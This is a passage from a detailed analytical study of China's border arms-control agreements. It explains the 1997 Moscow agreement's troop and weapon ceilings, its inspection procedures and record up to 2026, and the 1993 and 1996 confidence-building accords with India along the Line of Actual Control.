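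Such invitations also matter less in Europe, because a state with doubts can demand an inspection. The receiving state must reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request. They may spend up to 48 hours in the area they chose, on the ground or in the air, although the host can keep them out of certain sensitive sites. No state has to accept more than three such inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The northern border had no compulsory inspections until the Moscow agreement.

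China probably asked for the weaker duties on openness, since the other four states had already accepted the stronger ones in Europe. Vorobyov's remark that military openness was new and sensitive for China also suggests this. But Russia may have wanted looser rules too, because many of its Far East forces were close to the border. The published documents do not show which side proposed the changes.

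### A worked example

Suppose China plans an exercise with 26,000 regular soldiers in its part of the zone on the eastern section, starting on 1 September. Of these, 16,000 already serve in the zone, and the other 10,000 enter it together on 25 August from bases farther inland.

The exercise is lawful because it stays below 40,000 participants, but it uses up the one exercise above 25,000 that China may hold there that year. China then has these duties towards Russia:

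- By 2 August, 30 days before the start, it must invite observers. The exercise is above 25,000 but below 35,000, so this duty depends on reciprocity.
- By 15 August it must announce the arrival of the 10,000 soldiers from inland, because they exceed the threshold of 9,000.
- By 22 August it must announce the exercise itself, because it has more than 25,000 participants. If China sends all the required details by 15 August, one notice can cover both the arrival and the exercise.
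- During the exercise, no more than one regiment may take part in live firing within 15 kilometres of the border, and China must take the precautions against accidents in Article 8.
- If Russia asks about something unclear, China must answer within seven days, or within two in an emergency.

Russia must reply to the invitation at least ten days before its observers are due, so if they are to arrive on 1 September, that deadline is also 22 August. Between European states, the Vienna Document would have required the notice by 21 July, and the duty to invite observers would not have depended on reciprocity.

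A small change in the plan would remove several of these duties. If the exercise had 24,000 participants, China would no longer have to announce it or invite observers, and it would not count towards the yearly limit. China would still have to announce the 10,000 soldiers arriving from inland. If it also used only troops already in the zone, it would not have to give Russia any notice.

Suppose China moves the original exercise, with its 26,000 participants, to its border with Kazakhstan. The limit there is 4,000, so the exercise would be more than six times the limit and unlawful even if China gave notice and invited observers. China could hold it more than 100 kilometres from the border, where notice and invitations are voluntary. It could also cut the exercise to 4,000 soldiers and 50 tanks and hold it inside the zone. Kazakhstan would then have no right to advance notice or to send observers.

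The 10,000 soldiers from inland could still enter the zone near Kazakhstan if they did not hold an exercise there. China would have to give ten days' notice and respect the general ban on threatening activity in Article 1, but the 1996 agreement did not limit the number of troops China could bring in. The five states first agreed on such limits in the Moscow agreement a year later.

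## The 1997 Moscow agreement: ceilings on troops and weapons

The Moscow agreement limits the forces each side may keep near the border all year. China may station no more than 11,000 regular soldiers within 100 kilometres of the whole western section, which covers its borders with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The 10,000 soldiers in the last example could therefore move to the Kazakh border only if China had no more than 1,000 regular soldiers already in the western part of the zone.

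China's president, Jiang Zemin, called the agreement the first treaty in the Asia-Pacific region on reducing military forces, RFE/RL (1997) reported from the signing ceremony. The governments released few details at the time, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997).

*Arms Control in the Caucasus*, a 2003 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the full set of numbers. *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, a copy of the treaty from the Kazakh law firm Заң және Құқық, gives the same numbers, so the ceilings are certain. Several of the finer counting rules are less certain because that copy is a poor machine translation, and readers have to reconstruct some clauses from context.

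### The ceilings

Each ceiling applies once to China and once to the Joint Party.

| Category | Eastern section | Western section | Total for each side | Of which in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces, personnel | 104,400 | 11,000 | 115,400 | – |
| Air force, personnel | 14,100 | 0 | 14,100 | – |
| Air-defence aviation, personnel | 900 | 0 | 900 | – |
| **All regular forces, personnel** | **119,400** | **11,000** | **130,400** | – |
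| Battle tanks | 3,810 | 90 | 3,900 | 850 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,670 | 220 | 5,890 | 1,370 |
| Artillery systems | 4,510 | 30 | 4,540 | 1,550 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 0 | 96 | 12 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 0 | 434 | 0 |
| Border troops, personnel | 38,500 | 16,500 | 55,000 | – |
| Border troops, armoured vehicles | 680 | 140 | 820 | – |
| Border troops, combat helicopters | 70 | 10 | 80 | – |

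According to Our China Story (2025), the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman gave the total in 1997 as 130,400 troops for each side. This is the most often quoted figure, but it excludes border troops, who have a separate ceiling. With them, each side may keep 185,400 troops in the zone.

Almost all the troops and weapons the agreement permits are in the eastern section, where Russia is China's only neighbour. That section has more than nine-tenths of the permitted regular troops and all but 90 of the tanks. The 3,810 tanks that FAS calls the Russian quota are the Joint Party's ceiling for the eastern section. FAS also lists 4,500 armoured vehicles for Russia, which matches neither the agreement's eastern total of 5,670 nor the 4,300 of these allowed in active units.

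The ceilings for the western section are very low. Neither side's regular forces may keep any combat aircraft, combat helicopters or tactical missile launchers within 100 kilometres of the border. The agreement allows more border troops than regular soldiers in this zone, and only the border troops may have combat helicopters, up to a limit of ten. To attack across this section, an army would first have to bring in most of its equipment from outside the zone, which would give its neighbour some chance of noticing.

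The articles on ceilings set one combined figure for Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, without dividing it among them. This matters most to the smaller states, because the 100-kilometre-deep border zone covers much of their territory. In Kyrgyzstan, the zone includes the town of Naryn and stops about 13 kilometres short of Osh.

### What counts towards the ceilings

Under the agreement's definitions, each side must count artillery with a calibre of 122 millimetres or more, the threshold Russia had proposed for the Shanghai agreement. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which set ceilings on armies in Europe, counts guns from 100 millimetres, so it limits some lighter guns that the Moscow agreement leaves out. But the Moscow agreement also limits launchers for tactical missiles with ranges of up to 500 kilometres, which the CFE Treaty does not cover.

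Aircraft used only for basic pilot training do not count toward the ceilings. Reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft do not count either, but each side must tell the other the number, types and locations of those it has.

Weapons in storage count towards the total, and the treaty also separately limits those in active units. Of the 3,900 tanks allowed to each side, 3,050 may be in active units and 850 in storage. Artillery has the largest reserve, with about a third of the permitted guns in storage. All the permitted storage is in the eastern section. The separate figures matter because a stored tank needs a crew, fuel and usually repairs before it can fight, so moving tanks from depots to regiments would be a sign of preparation for war even if the total stayed the same.

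Troop numbers may exceed the ceiling for limited periods, apparently to allow for the planned replacement of personnel. A side may exceed it by up to 35 per cent once a year or by up to 30 per cent twice a year. Each period may last up to 90 days, and the side must notify the other. The two options probably reflect conscription, because Russia called up recruits twice a year and China once, and new soldiers would arrive before the old ones had left.

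Under this generous allowance, a side at its ceiling could have about 176,000 regular soldiers in the zone for three months, or about 169,500 for two three-month periods, half the year in total. The articles on ceilings contain no similar allowance for weapons.

The ceilings exclude weapons that are still in production or used for research and development, as well as weapons that pass through the zone and leave within 15 days. Russia clearly needed the transit rule because the Trans-Siberian Railway crosses the outer edge of the zone several times, so trains carrying tanks across Siberia would repeatedly enter and leave it. Another exemption is hard to understand in translation, but it probably covers equipment that has left service and is awaiting disposal.

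Suppose Russia is exactly at its tank ceiling in the east, with 2,960 tanks in active units and 850 in storage. If it takes 50 tanks out of storage to equip a regiment in the zone, it exceeds the figure for active units, although its total is unchanged. If a train carries 50 other tanks through the zone in a week, they do not count towards the ceiling. If those 50 tanks stop in the zone for an exercise, they probably do count, and Russia would have to move 50 others out first. Under the Shanghai agreement alone, Russia could have brought them in without giving notice, because the threshold for notice is 250 tanks.

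An army could also try to evade the ceilings by transferring soldiers and vehicles to another service, but Article 3 seems to forbid this. As far as the translation can be understood, the parties may not transfer units due for reduction to branches of the armed forces that the agreement does not limit, or to the border troops in the zone.

The 100-kilometre zone was hard to draw because parts of the boundary were still in dispute in 1997. A protocol on geography defines the zone by its distance from the border and describes its outer edge village by village. It provides for corrections once the states settle the disputed stretches. It also seems to prevent either side from using the zone maps as evidence in the boundary talks, so Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan could accept a line on a military map without weakening their territorial claims.

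### Two years to make the cuts

The agreement took effect on 6 August 1999, more than two years after the signing. The ceilings on border troops applied from that day. Each side had 24 months to bring its regular forces below the limits, so the main ceilings were not binding until August 2001.

A side could reduce its troops by disbanding whole formations, cutting posts within them, or moving them out of the zone. It could destroy surplus weapons, dismantle them, convert them to civilian use or put them on static display. In translation, the agreement appears to have required a side to move withdrawn troops and weapons a considerable distance from the zone.

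SIPRI describes the rule for equipment more strictly, as a duty to destroy it or, in some cases, convert it. The difference matters because Moscow had wanted withdrawal to count as a reduction in the 1990 talks. Заң және Құқық's text suggests that Russia largely got its way and that China received a partial safeguard in return, since withdrawn tanks could not be kept just outside the 100-kilometre line.

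### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement does not cover strategic missiles, long-range aviation or the navy. Limiting missiles and bombers within 100 kilometres of the border would have done little, because those that can reach Beijing or Moscow can be based farther away.

The exemption for the navy matters mainly for seagoing ships, above all those of Russia's Pacific Fleet at Vladivostok, which is inside the zone. According to SIPRI, neither side may station its navy's river warships in the zone despite the exemption. The Shanghai agreement had already restricted such ships to temporary visits.

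Russia also got special treatment for two areas around its most important bases in the Far East, at Khabarovsk and Vladivostok. Troops and weapons there count towards the ceilings, but Russia reports only their total numbers, and Chinese inspectors may not visit. SIPRI traces the idea to a 1992 Russian proposal and links it to the headquarters, strategic communications and repair works in the two cities. The protocol on geography lists no such area in China.

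On paper this was a one-sided concession, and it was a real one because the Joint Party's eastern total includes a number that China cannot check on the ground. If Russia kept more troops at Khabarovsk than it declared, inspecting every other garrison in the zone would not reveal it, although satellites and other intelligence might.

China nevertheless had good reasons to accept the exemption. The troops in both cities still counted toward the ceiling, which mattered more to China than seeing inside their barracks. Russia had asked for the exemption since 1992 and might well have refused any ceiling that exposed its regional headquarters. China also gave up little secrecy, because its main forces were outside the zone and it had little there that needed a special area. Russia, by contrast, had to open most of its border garrisons to inspection.

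China probably welcomed the other exemptions because they also kept its own nuclear missiles, bombers and navy out of the declarations and inspections. A treaty that counted Russia's strategic missiles would have had to count China's too, and China had far fewer and relied more on concealing them.

### Duration and withdrawal

The agreement initially ran until 31 December 2020. After that, it renews automatically for five years at a time unless a party gives written notice that it wants to stop. The treaty text and SIPRI both indicate that extension is automatic, but Our China Story reports the Chinese spokesman as saying that it would need mutual consent.

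If an extension needed consent, the five governments would have had to agree again in 2020 and 2025, and any one of them could have let the agreement lapse by doing nothing. Under automatic extension, a government has to act to end it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs treated the agreement as still in operation in April 2026, so the agreement has presumably been extended twice, and its present term runs to the end of 2030.

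Either side may also end the agreement early by written notice. A single state in the Joint Party may leave without ending it for the others, but the remaining parties must then apparently negotiate over the ceilings and the area they cover. This would be necessary because the four states share the ceilings. If Kazakhstan left, for example, then without new ceilings Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan would share a western allowance meant for a much longer border, and China would still be limited to 11,000 soldiers along the remaining border.

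### Whether the ceilings bound anyone

*China-Russia Border Pact Approved* (1997), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, reported that five nations had pledged to reduce their troops along 4,300 miles of border. But the ceilings required much more of Russia than of China, and even the extent of Russia's obligations is open to dispute.

According to FAS, the agreement envisaged a 15 per cent cut in Russian forces in the zone. Neither side publishes its actual troop strength, but the ceilings allow a rough estimate of the cut. If it brought Russia's regular troops down to the eastern limit of 119,400, their number fell by about 21,000 from about 140,000. Gorbachev had promised, without any treaty, to withdraw nearly ten times as many from the Soviet forces facing China.

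The agreement plausibly caused this last reduction. Russia was short of money and was already shrinking its army, but it could have made the savings elsewhere and kept its garrisons near China at full strength. The agreement set where Russia had to make cuts and by when. It also made the cuts hard to reverse, because Russia would have to break a treaty to bring the troops back, whereas Gorbachev's successors could have undone his withdrawal with an order. SIPRI reports that the parties reduced their excess forces and equipment within the two years, and that the joint body overseeing the agreement confirmed this in November 2001.

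There is a stronger case that the agreement mainly recorded what had already happened. Dmitri Trofimov, in SIPRI's chapter on Central Asia, concludes that the terms were not onerous for Russia because the limits were close to its actual strength in 1997. He therefore regards the reductions as no more than a confidence-building measure. According to FAS, Russia was to make its 15 per cent cut over two years as part of its own military reform. The promise therefore required little of Russia that it did not already intend to do.

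Russia also had political reasons to make such a promise when it did. Moscow presented the treaty as a better way to handle security than enlarging military blocs, which the Jamestown Foundation read as a criticism of NATO's plans to expand. Trofimov writes that Russian leaders were increasingly aware of their weak position east of the Urals, and that Russia needed arms sales to China to keep some of its defence plants open. The treaty suited Moscow because it cut few useful troops, reassured an important customer and embarrassed NATO.

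The ceilings required almost nothing of China in 1997. Trofimov writes that China had only border defences in the zone, so the agreement allowed it to add troops and weapons up to the limits. The zone would have had to be about 300 kilometres deep to reach China's regular forces, which fits the CIA's 1986 estimate. If Trofimov is right, the equal ceilings required a modest cut from Russia while allowing China to build up.

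The Chinese ceiling still has some value, because a limit far above a country's present strength restricts what it can do later. In 1997 the ceilings mainly restrained Russia, but China's army was growing richer while Russia's was growing weaker. As Chinese power grew, Russia had more reason to value the limit on China. The Central Asian states gained more certain protection, because the western limits of 90 tanks and no combat aircraft are low enough to constrain a large army immediately.

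There is also some evidence that both armies found the agreements a burden. At one stage some thought that Mongolia, which borders both Russia and China, might join the agreements. According to SIPRI, neither the Russian nor the Chinese defence ministry supported this, because each would have had to keep its military activity open and predictable in another 100-kilometre strip. This suggests that declaring forces and receiving inspectors troubled the two ministries more than the limits on troops and weapons did.

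Russia's conduct in Europe at the same time is a reason for caution about whether the ceilings would hold in a crisis. In the autumn of 1999, shortly after the reductions on the Chinese border began, Russia told NATO countries that it had exceeded its CFE limits on heavy weapons in the North Caucasus, where it was fighting its second war in Chechnya. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, promised to return to the permitted levels once conditions allowed, but Russia did not announce that it had done so until December 2001. Russia put the war ahead of the limits even though the CFE treaty had more parties and much more experienced inspectors than the Moscow agreement. No war on the Chinese border has given either side a similar reason to exceed the northern ceilings.

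## How the northern agreements are inspected

Article 10 of the Moscow agreement requires each side to let the other's officers inspect its forces in the 100-kilometre zone, and a protocol on control sets out the procedure. Several of the detailed rules in this section are probable readings, because they rely on the machine translation published by Заң және Құқық.

### What the inspectors check, and how often

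The inspections depend on the data exchange. Each side gives the other a list of its units in the zone, showing each unit's registration number, location, number of personnel and number of weapons in each limited category. A separate list covers storage depots. Inspectors visit one of the listed places and compare what they find with the entry.

The places open to inspection include depots, brigades, regiments, separate battalions and border troop units. A battalion stationed at least 10 kilometres from its parent unit counts as a separate site. Without this rule, an army could keep undeclared tanks with a distant battalion and show inspectors only the main barracks.

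During the two years of reductions, each side could make three inspections a year on the eastern section and three on the western. Since then, each side has been allowed two a year on each section, for a combined total of eight a year. According to IDSA's *China Military Digest* (2026), a monthly bulletin from an Indian defence research institute, the yearly programme has four rounds and eight inspections in total. Each round apparently includes one visit in each direction, and the programme uses the whole quota.

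The translation is unclear about how many units this covers. One clause allows a team to check up to three sites during an inspection, which would let the Joint Party inspect up to twelve Chinese sites a year. Another counts each site as a separate inspection, which would limit it to four. Either number is small for a border of more than 7,600 kilometres, but the inspected side does not choose the sites, so a false entry for any unit carries some risk of discovery.

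The four states of the Joint Party share one inspection quota. China's two visits a year to the western section have to cover Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and a short stretch of Russia, so Chinese officers could go years without visiting a Tajik unit. According to a catalogue entry at Russia's Presidential Library, the four governments also have a protocol among themselves on how to carry out the two agreements, and they later amended it.

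### A routine visit

Each side keeps a list of up to 100 inspectors, with their dates of birth and passport numbers, and can change it once a year. The other side has 30 days to demand that a name be removed. Approved inspectors have most diplomatic immunities while they work, so the host cannot arrest them for what they see.

The inspecting side must give at least ten days' notice. It names the inspectors, the border crossing they will use, their arrival time and the registration number of the site they will visit first. The host replies within three days. It cannot refuse access to a declared site and can postpone the visit only because of circumstances beyond its control (*force majeure*). If it postpones, the inspecting side may send a new notice.

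Ten days' notice is much longer than the Vienna Document's 36 hours, and it gives the host time to move equipment out of a barracks. The Moscow protocol partly offsets this by allowing a team to carry out up to three inspections in succession. The team apparently needs to announce the next site only three hours before it leaves its current one, so the host would have only a few hours to prepare any site after the first.

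No more than seven inspectors may come at once. Officers of the host country meet them at the border and check their equipment, which may include binoculars, cameras, tape measures, compasses and portable computers. The host chooses the route but must normally get the team to the first site within 12 hours, or 18 if it is hard to reach. The inspecting side pays for travel to and from the border crossing, and the host pays for transport, food, lodging and medical care inside its territory.

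At the site, the escorts give the team a plan of the grounds and a briefing of up to an hour. They must explain any difference between the numbers in the last data exchange and what is there that day, since some of a regiment's vehicles may be away for repair or training. The team may then stay for up to 24 hours.

Inspectors may enter places that could hold weapons limited by the agreements, and may look inside aircraft shelters. They may not enter rooms with doorways less than two metres wide. This protects offices and communications rooms without weakening verification much, because a tank would not fit through the door.

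The host's right to cover sensitive equipment and close "sensitive points" leaves a larger gap. The host should keep these points few, and its officers must state whether a closed place or covered object contains limited weapons and, if so, how many. The inspectors have to accept that statement without checking it. Photographs are also restricted, mainly to limited weapons standing in the open and matters the two sides could not settle on the spot.

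Before the team leaves, its head and the head of the escorts sign a report that records the weapons found and any disagreement. The escorts have two hours to add written comments. Each side keeps a copy, and neither may publish the findings without the other's consent.

Inspections do not take place at night, at weekends or on public holidays. Apparently, at least 30 days must pass between one team's departure and the next team's arrival on the same section. If so, an army would know after each inspection that no more inspectors could come to that section for a month.

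### Undeclared sites

The protocol also allows inspections on demand, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably keep its extra forces outside the declared sites. The inspecting side marks out an area on the map, which may cover no more than 16 square kilometres and measure no more than six kilometres across. The area may not include a declared site or the closed areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok.

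The side with doubts must first ask for an explanation, and the other side has seven days to reply. An inspection can follow only if the reply does not settle the matter, and it requires the usual ten days' notice. If the host used its full seven days, the inspectors would arrive at least 17 days after the first question. A tank battalion could leave the area in one night, although satellites might detect the move.

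The explicit ban on refusing inspections seems to apply only to declared sites, so the host may have more room to resist an inspection on demand. Each inspection on demand also counts against the quota, so it replaces a routine visit. The procedure can help a government that already knows from its own intelligence where to look, but it is too slow and narrow for searching the zone.

### Checking the reductions

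Inspectors had more access to the destruction of surplus weapons between 1999 and 2001. The side making a reduction had to announce it 45 days ahead, giving the place, the dates, the units the weapons came from and the method. The other side's inspectors could attend at any time during the work. They could note the weapons' factory serial numbers before and after destruction and compare them with a register kept at the site. For a tank, the prescribed methods included cutting a section out of the hull or blowing the vehicle up, so that no workshop could easily restore it.

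The protocol on reductions also lists the types of weapon then in the zone. The Joint Party listed five types of tank, from the light PT-76 to the modern T-80, along with missile launchers and several types of helicopter. China listed no tanks, tactical missiles or combat helicopters. It listed one type of armoured personnel carrier, some artillery and the J-6, a fighter based on a Soviet design of the 1950s.

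This supports Dmitri Trofimov's statement in the SIPRI study that China had only border defences in the zone. It also means China gave up less by accepting inspection. In 1997 Chinese officers gained the right to count Russian tanks, but officers from the other four states would have found no Chinese tanks in the zone.

If either side brings a new type of weapon into the zone, it must tell the other within 30 days. The Chinese part of the list may therefore have grown a lot since 1997, but the notices are secret.

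### The Joint Control Group

The Joint Control Group, which English-language Chinese sources call the Joint Supervisory Group, consists of diplomats and military specialists from the five states. It normally meets twice a year. Either side can call an extra meeting, which should take place within 15 days of the request.

The group discusses how the parties are carrying out the agreement and deals with unclear points and disputes, including those that arise during inspections. It also agrees on the format of inspection reports. At its meetings the two sides apparently report changes to their units in the zone since the last session, which keeps the lists more current than a yearly exchange would.

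All the group's members work for the governments whose conduct they review, and the protocol provides for no outside arbitrator. If Russia and China disagreed about a count, the group could only keep talking until they agreed.

### Inspections from 1999 to 2026

The parties began using the system soon after the agreement took effect. A Russian foreign ministry briefing, quoted in FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas News*, describes a first trial inspection in Primorye (the Maritime Territory) on 11–16 October 1999. Russia and China inspected some ground troop, air force and border service facilities. The deadline for exchanging lists of inspectors had passed six days before the inspection.

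By late 2017 the two sides had carried out more than 140 inspections and held more than 30 meetings, according to Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017), which drew on the Chinese army's newspaper. The quotas would have allowed about 150 inspections between August 1999 and August 2017. If the newspaper counted each side's visits separately, the parties used more than nine-tenths of their quota. The number of meetings also fits a body that meets twice a year. This regularity over 18 years is good evidence that inspections had become routine for the officers involved and that Beijing did not avoid the duty it had accepted.

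The Joint Control Group met in June 2025 at Cholpon-Ata, Kyrgyzstan. CentralasianLIGHT's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025) reports a statement by the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan that all five states were carrying out both agreements in full. The embassy also said troop levels were below the limits and the 2025 inspections were on schedule.

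The five states kept up inspections in 2026, which confirms that the Moscow agreement continued after 2025. Beijing marked the thirtieth anniversary of the Shanghai agreement that April with the letter from Foreign Minister Wang Yi to the Joint Control Group. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, Wang called the two agreements and their joint mechanism a successful example of building political trust. He wrote of friendship between generations and sticking together "through thick and thin". The summary does not mention ceilings or inspections.

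The first round of 2026 ran from 27 May to 4 June on the eastern section. Citing the Russian news agency Tass, Shi reports in *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’* that a Chinese team visited several facilities in Russia's Eastern Military District on 2 and 3 June, including an air-defence missile unit in the Jewish Autonomous Region, which borders China. This visit was probably China's half of the round.

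IDSA describes the next round, on the border between China and Kazakhstan, in more detail. On 9 June a nine-member team from the Joint Party crossed into Xinjiang at Khorgos and drove to a regiment of the Xinjiang Military Command. After a briefing on the regiment's personnel, types of equipment and barracks layout, the team inspected storage buildings. On 15 June nine Chinese officers crossed at Khorgos to inspect a unit of Kazakhstan's border guards.

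These visits follow the protocol closely, with a declared crossing point, a briefing and then a tour of the equipment storage sites. However, the teams had nine members, and the protocol seems to allow only seven inspectors. The other two may have been interpreters or support staff, or the parties may have changed the rule.

The rounds have also become social occasions. The 2026 programme included visits to border towns and cultural and sports events, and the Chinese army's newspaper described similar contests and performances in 2017. Officers who know one another may clear up misunderstandings more easily, but they may also be slower to report an awkward finding.

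### What outsiders can know

Outsiders can be fairly confident that the inspections happen. Russian and Chinese sources both describe them, often with dates and places, and the totals match the quotas. Outsiders know much less about what the inspectors find, because the declared strengths and the inspection reports are secret and every public statement on compliance comes from one of the parties.

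Shi recounts a Tass report that the Chinese team had confirmed that Russia had "fully met its international obligations", but this latest assurance came from the Russian district command whose units the team had just inspected. A two-day visit to a few facilities could show only that those facilities matched their entries. To judge the whole zone, the Chinese officers would have had to rely on Russia's own data, earlier inspections and whatever Chinese intelligence had collected.

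The claim that forces are below the limits is still plausible, because China started well under them, Russia had made its cuts by 2001, and neither has had an obvious reason to mass troops against the other since then. For the same reasons, the claim is little evidence of how well the inspections would work if a government tried to exceed the limits secretly.

Russia and China are also much closer than they were in 1997. President Vladimir Putin called the two countries "natural allies and partners" in the week of the June 2026 inspection. On 27 June their air forces flew their eleventh joint patrol, with bombers and fighters from both countries over the waters around Japan, according to IDSA. The two militaries therefore have ways to learn about each other besides inspections, and little reason to accuse each other in public.

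The record shows that China's army can tolerate compulsory inspection by foreign officers. China accepted it in 1997, when relations with Russia were friendly but less close than they later became, and has received inspectors for more than a quarter of a century. The terms suited China because the duty was mutual, the inspectors came by appointment and kept their findings secret, and the zone contained few of China's important forces.

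The published accounts mention no refusals, disputed counts or inspections on demand. The parties may have settled such cases privately in the Joint Control Group, as the secrecy rules require. If not, Beijing has never had to decide whether to admit foreign officers to an undeclared site when it distrusted their government.

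## The 1993 and 1996 accords with India

The 1993 and 1996 accords between China and India set rules on military exercises, aircraft and gunfire along the disputed Line of Actual Control (LAC). The two countries never agreed on force ceilings or inspections like those in China's agreements with Russia and the Central Asian states.

### The Indian proposal of 1992

In April 1992 the Indian foreign secretary, Jyotindra Nath Dixit, asked Shivshankar Menon, a China specialist then serving in Japan, whether India could settle its boundary dispute with China. Menon, who later steered the 1993 accord on the Indian side, recalls in Brookings' *Pacifying the Border* (2016) answering that a settlement was unlikely. In 1960 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had suggested that China might accept the McMahon Line in the east if India accepted Chinese control of Aksai Chin in the west. Deng Xiaoping last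 raised the idea in 1982. By 1985 China was asking for Tawang, a settled district in the east that no Indian government could easily give up.

Menon thought China might still agree to keep the peace along the existing positions. The killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had exposed divisions among China's leaders, and the Soviet Union had since collapsed. In his view, China's leaders were too insecure to give up land, because the Chinese public would see that as weakness, but their insecurity also made them want a quiet border with India.

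India also wanted a quiet border. Vijay Gokhale, a former foreign secretary and ambassador to China, mentions the violence in Punjab and Kashmir, which India blamed on Pakistan. In *India's negotiations with China*, an extract from his book on China, he argues that without an accord, the two armies might have been in close confrontation along the whole line while India was fighting in both places.

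The Indian proposal distinguished the boundary from the border. In Menon's usage, a boundary is a line that two states agree on and mark on maps and on the ground, and a border is the zone where their territories meet. India and China had no agreed boundary, but their armies could still keep the peace in the border zone while both governments maintained their claims. To do that, the two sides needed a common description of where each army stood.

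### Two versions of the line

The Line of Actual Control (LAC) was originally a Chinese concept. In a letter of 7 November 1959 to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, Zhou Enlai described it as the McMahon Line in the east and, in the west, the line up to which each side exercised actual control. During the 1962 war he wrote that the line was still basically the same, and China announced that it would withdraw its troops 20 kilometres behind it. In November 1962 Zhou also sent Asian and African leaders a map, which was not to scale and came with no detailed description of the line, according to *Stabilizing the Border* (Gokhale 2023), a paper for the research organisation Carnegie India.

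India rejected the concept in both years. According to Menon's Brookings chapter, India objected that the Chinese line was a set of disconnected points that could be joined in many ways, and that this vagueness would let China keep creeping forward. India also held that any such line should exclude China's gains by force, and so should follow the positions of 8 September 1962, before the Chinese attack. Nehru complained that China had advanced 40 or 60 kilometres and was now offering to withdraw 20.

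The two versions coincide along much of the frontier. In the east, both mostly follow the high Himalayan watershed, but they differ at Longju and Asaphila and, more seriously, around Thagla and the Sumdorong Chu valley, near Bhutan. In the west, they differ at places including Depsang, Demchok and Chushul.

The Sumdorong Chu valley shows how such a difference can arise. The British official Henry McMahon drew his line in 1914 with a pen so thick that in some places the ink covers a strip five kilometres wide. His map places the valley north of the line, although it lies south of the watershed that the line was supposed to follow. China could therefore rely on the map, and India on the principle that the line follows the watershed.

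For some years after 1962, neither army patrolled much of the frontier. Both gradually returned from the 1970s, and where their versions of the LAC overlapped, their patrols crossed the same ground. Joshi, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, describes the LAC as the result of each side linking up its positions on its own map. Most of those positions are in uninhabited country, so there are few villages or farms to show who holds a given slope.

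### The 1993 accord

China wanted the 1993 accord to mention "the LAC of 7 November 1959", but India refused to sign a text that did. The negotiators left out the date and added a sentence to Article 1 saying that the two sides would, when necessary, jointly check and determine the segments where their views differed. In his book, Gokhale takes this as a sign that India did not share China's idea of the line, but concedes that it did not conclusively reject the Chinese version either. The book describes the negotiations as long and very hard. Most of the effort probably went into the line, since Gokhale writes in his 2023 paper, citing the lead Indian negotiator, that everything else went quickly once the two sides had got round this problem.

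Article 1 of the 1993 *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* bars both sides from using or threatening force. Both must "strictly respect and observe" the Line of Actual Control (LAC), and neither side's activities may overstep it. Soldiers who cross the line must pull back at once when the other side cautions them. The Stimson Center provides the full text.

This rule works well when a patrol accidentally strays across a line that both governments accept. Where the line is disputed, each patrol can believe it is on its own side and caution the other, and the accord has no rule for deciding which should leave.

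Under Article 6, references to the LAC do not prejudice either government's position on the boundary, so India could respect a line that left Aksai Chin in Chinese hands and still claim Aksai Chin. China could do the same with Arunachal Pradesh. Neither government could easily have signed without this clause. But it protected only legal claims, and a government that gave way on where a stretch of the LAC ran would still have to stop patrolling ground its soldiers had patrolled before. This became important when the two sides began to compare maps.

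In Article 2 both sides promise to keep their forces along the line to a minimum level compatible with friendly relations, and to reduce them to ceilings in conformity with "the principle of mutual and equal security". The accord leaves the ceilings, and the extent, depth, timing and nature of the reductions, to later consultations. Article 7 also leaves the form, method, scale and content of verification to later consultations. Article 3 restricts exercises of "specified levels" in "mutually identified zones" but does not define the levels or identify the zones.

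The accord therefore specifies no number of soldiers or weapons and no distance from the line. From the day it was signed, it committed both sides to the status quo and assigned a group of diplomats and officers to work out the rest. It has no expiry date and, unlike the Shanghai agreement, no procedure for withdrawing from it.

### Mutual and equal security

The phrase matters because India did not want equal numbers. The line is harder to reach from the Indian side, where troops have to climb through steep valleys, than across the Tibetan plateau. Gokhale's 2023 paper reports that Indian officials told the Chinese that this disadvantage ruled out parity, and that China agreed the two sides should define the principle before reducing any forces. Sidhu and Yuan (2001), in *Resolving the Sino-Indian Border Dispute*, describe the Indian position as a demand for "equitable rather than equal"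 measures.

Equal ceilings would favour the side that can reinforce faster, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each side may keep 20,000 soldiers in one sector. China can bring in another 10,000 within a week, and India needs three weeks to do the same. A week into a crisis, 30,000 Chinese soldiers would face 20,000 Indians, and China would keep that advantage for another two weeks. India could reasonably ask for a higher ceiling than China's, or for a zone that reached further into Tibet. China could reply that a higher ceiling would give India a permanent majority at the line to offset an advantage that China might never use.

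China, Russia and the Central Asian states had faced a similar problem but still agreed on equal troop ceilings. India had ruled out equal ceilings from the start, so it and China had to work out how mountains and roads should affect the number of soldiers each side could keep.

China and India also disagreed about how many troops were there. Chinese accounts cited by Sidhu and Yuan put 240,000 Indian and 40,000 Chinese soldiers in the border areas, while some Indian sources estimated that China kept between 180,000 and 300,000 soldiers in Tibet. Both sets of figures may be roughly right, because the Indian estimates include soldiers in central Tibet, outside the border areas. Whether those soldiers should count towards a ceiling depends on how deep the zone is and how fast they can reach the line, and the two governments had not agreed on either point.

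### What the 1996 accord added

The *Fact-Sheet on Agreements Signed* (1997), which appeared in India's Journal of Peace Studies, summarises the second accord article by article.

Article III goes further into the ceilings than the 1993 text. They are to cover the field army, border defence forces, paramilitary forces and any other category the two sides agree on. The weapons to be limited are:

- combat tanks;
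- infantry combat vehicles;
- guns, including howitzers, of 75 millimetres or more;
- mortars of 120 millimetres or more;
- surface-to-surface missiles;
- surface-to-air missiles;
- any other weapon system the two sides agree on.

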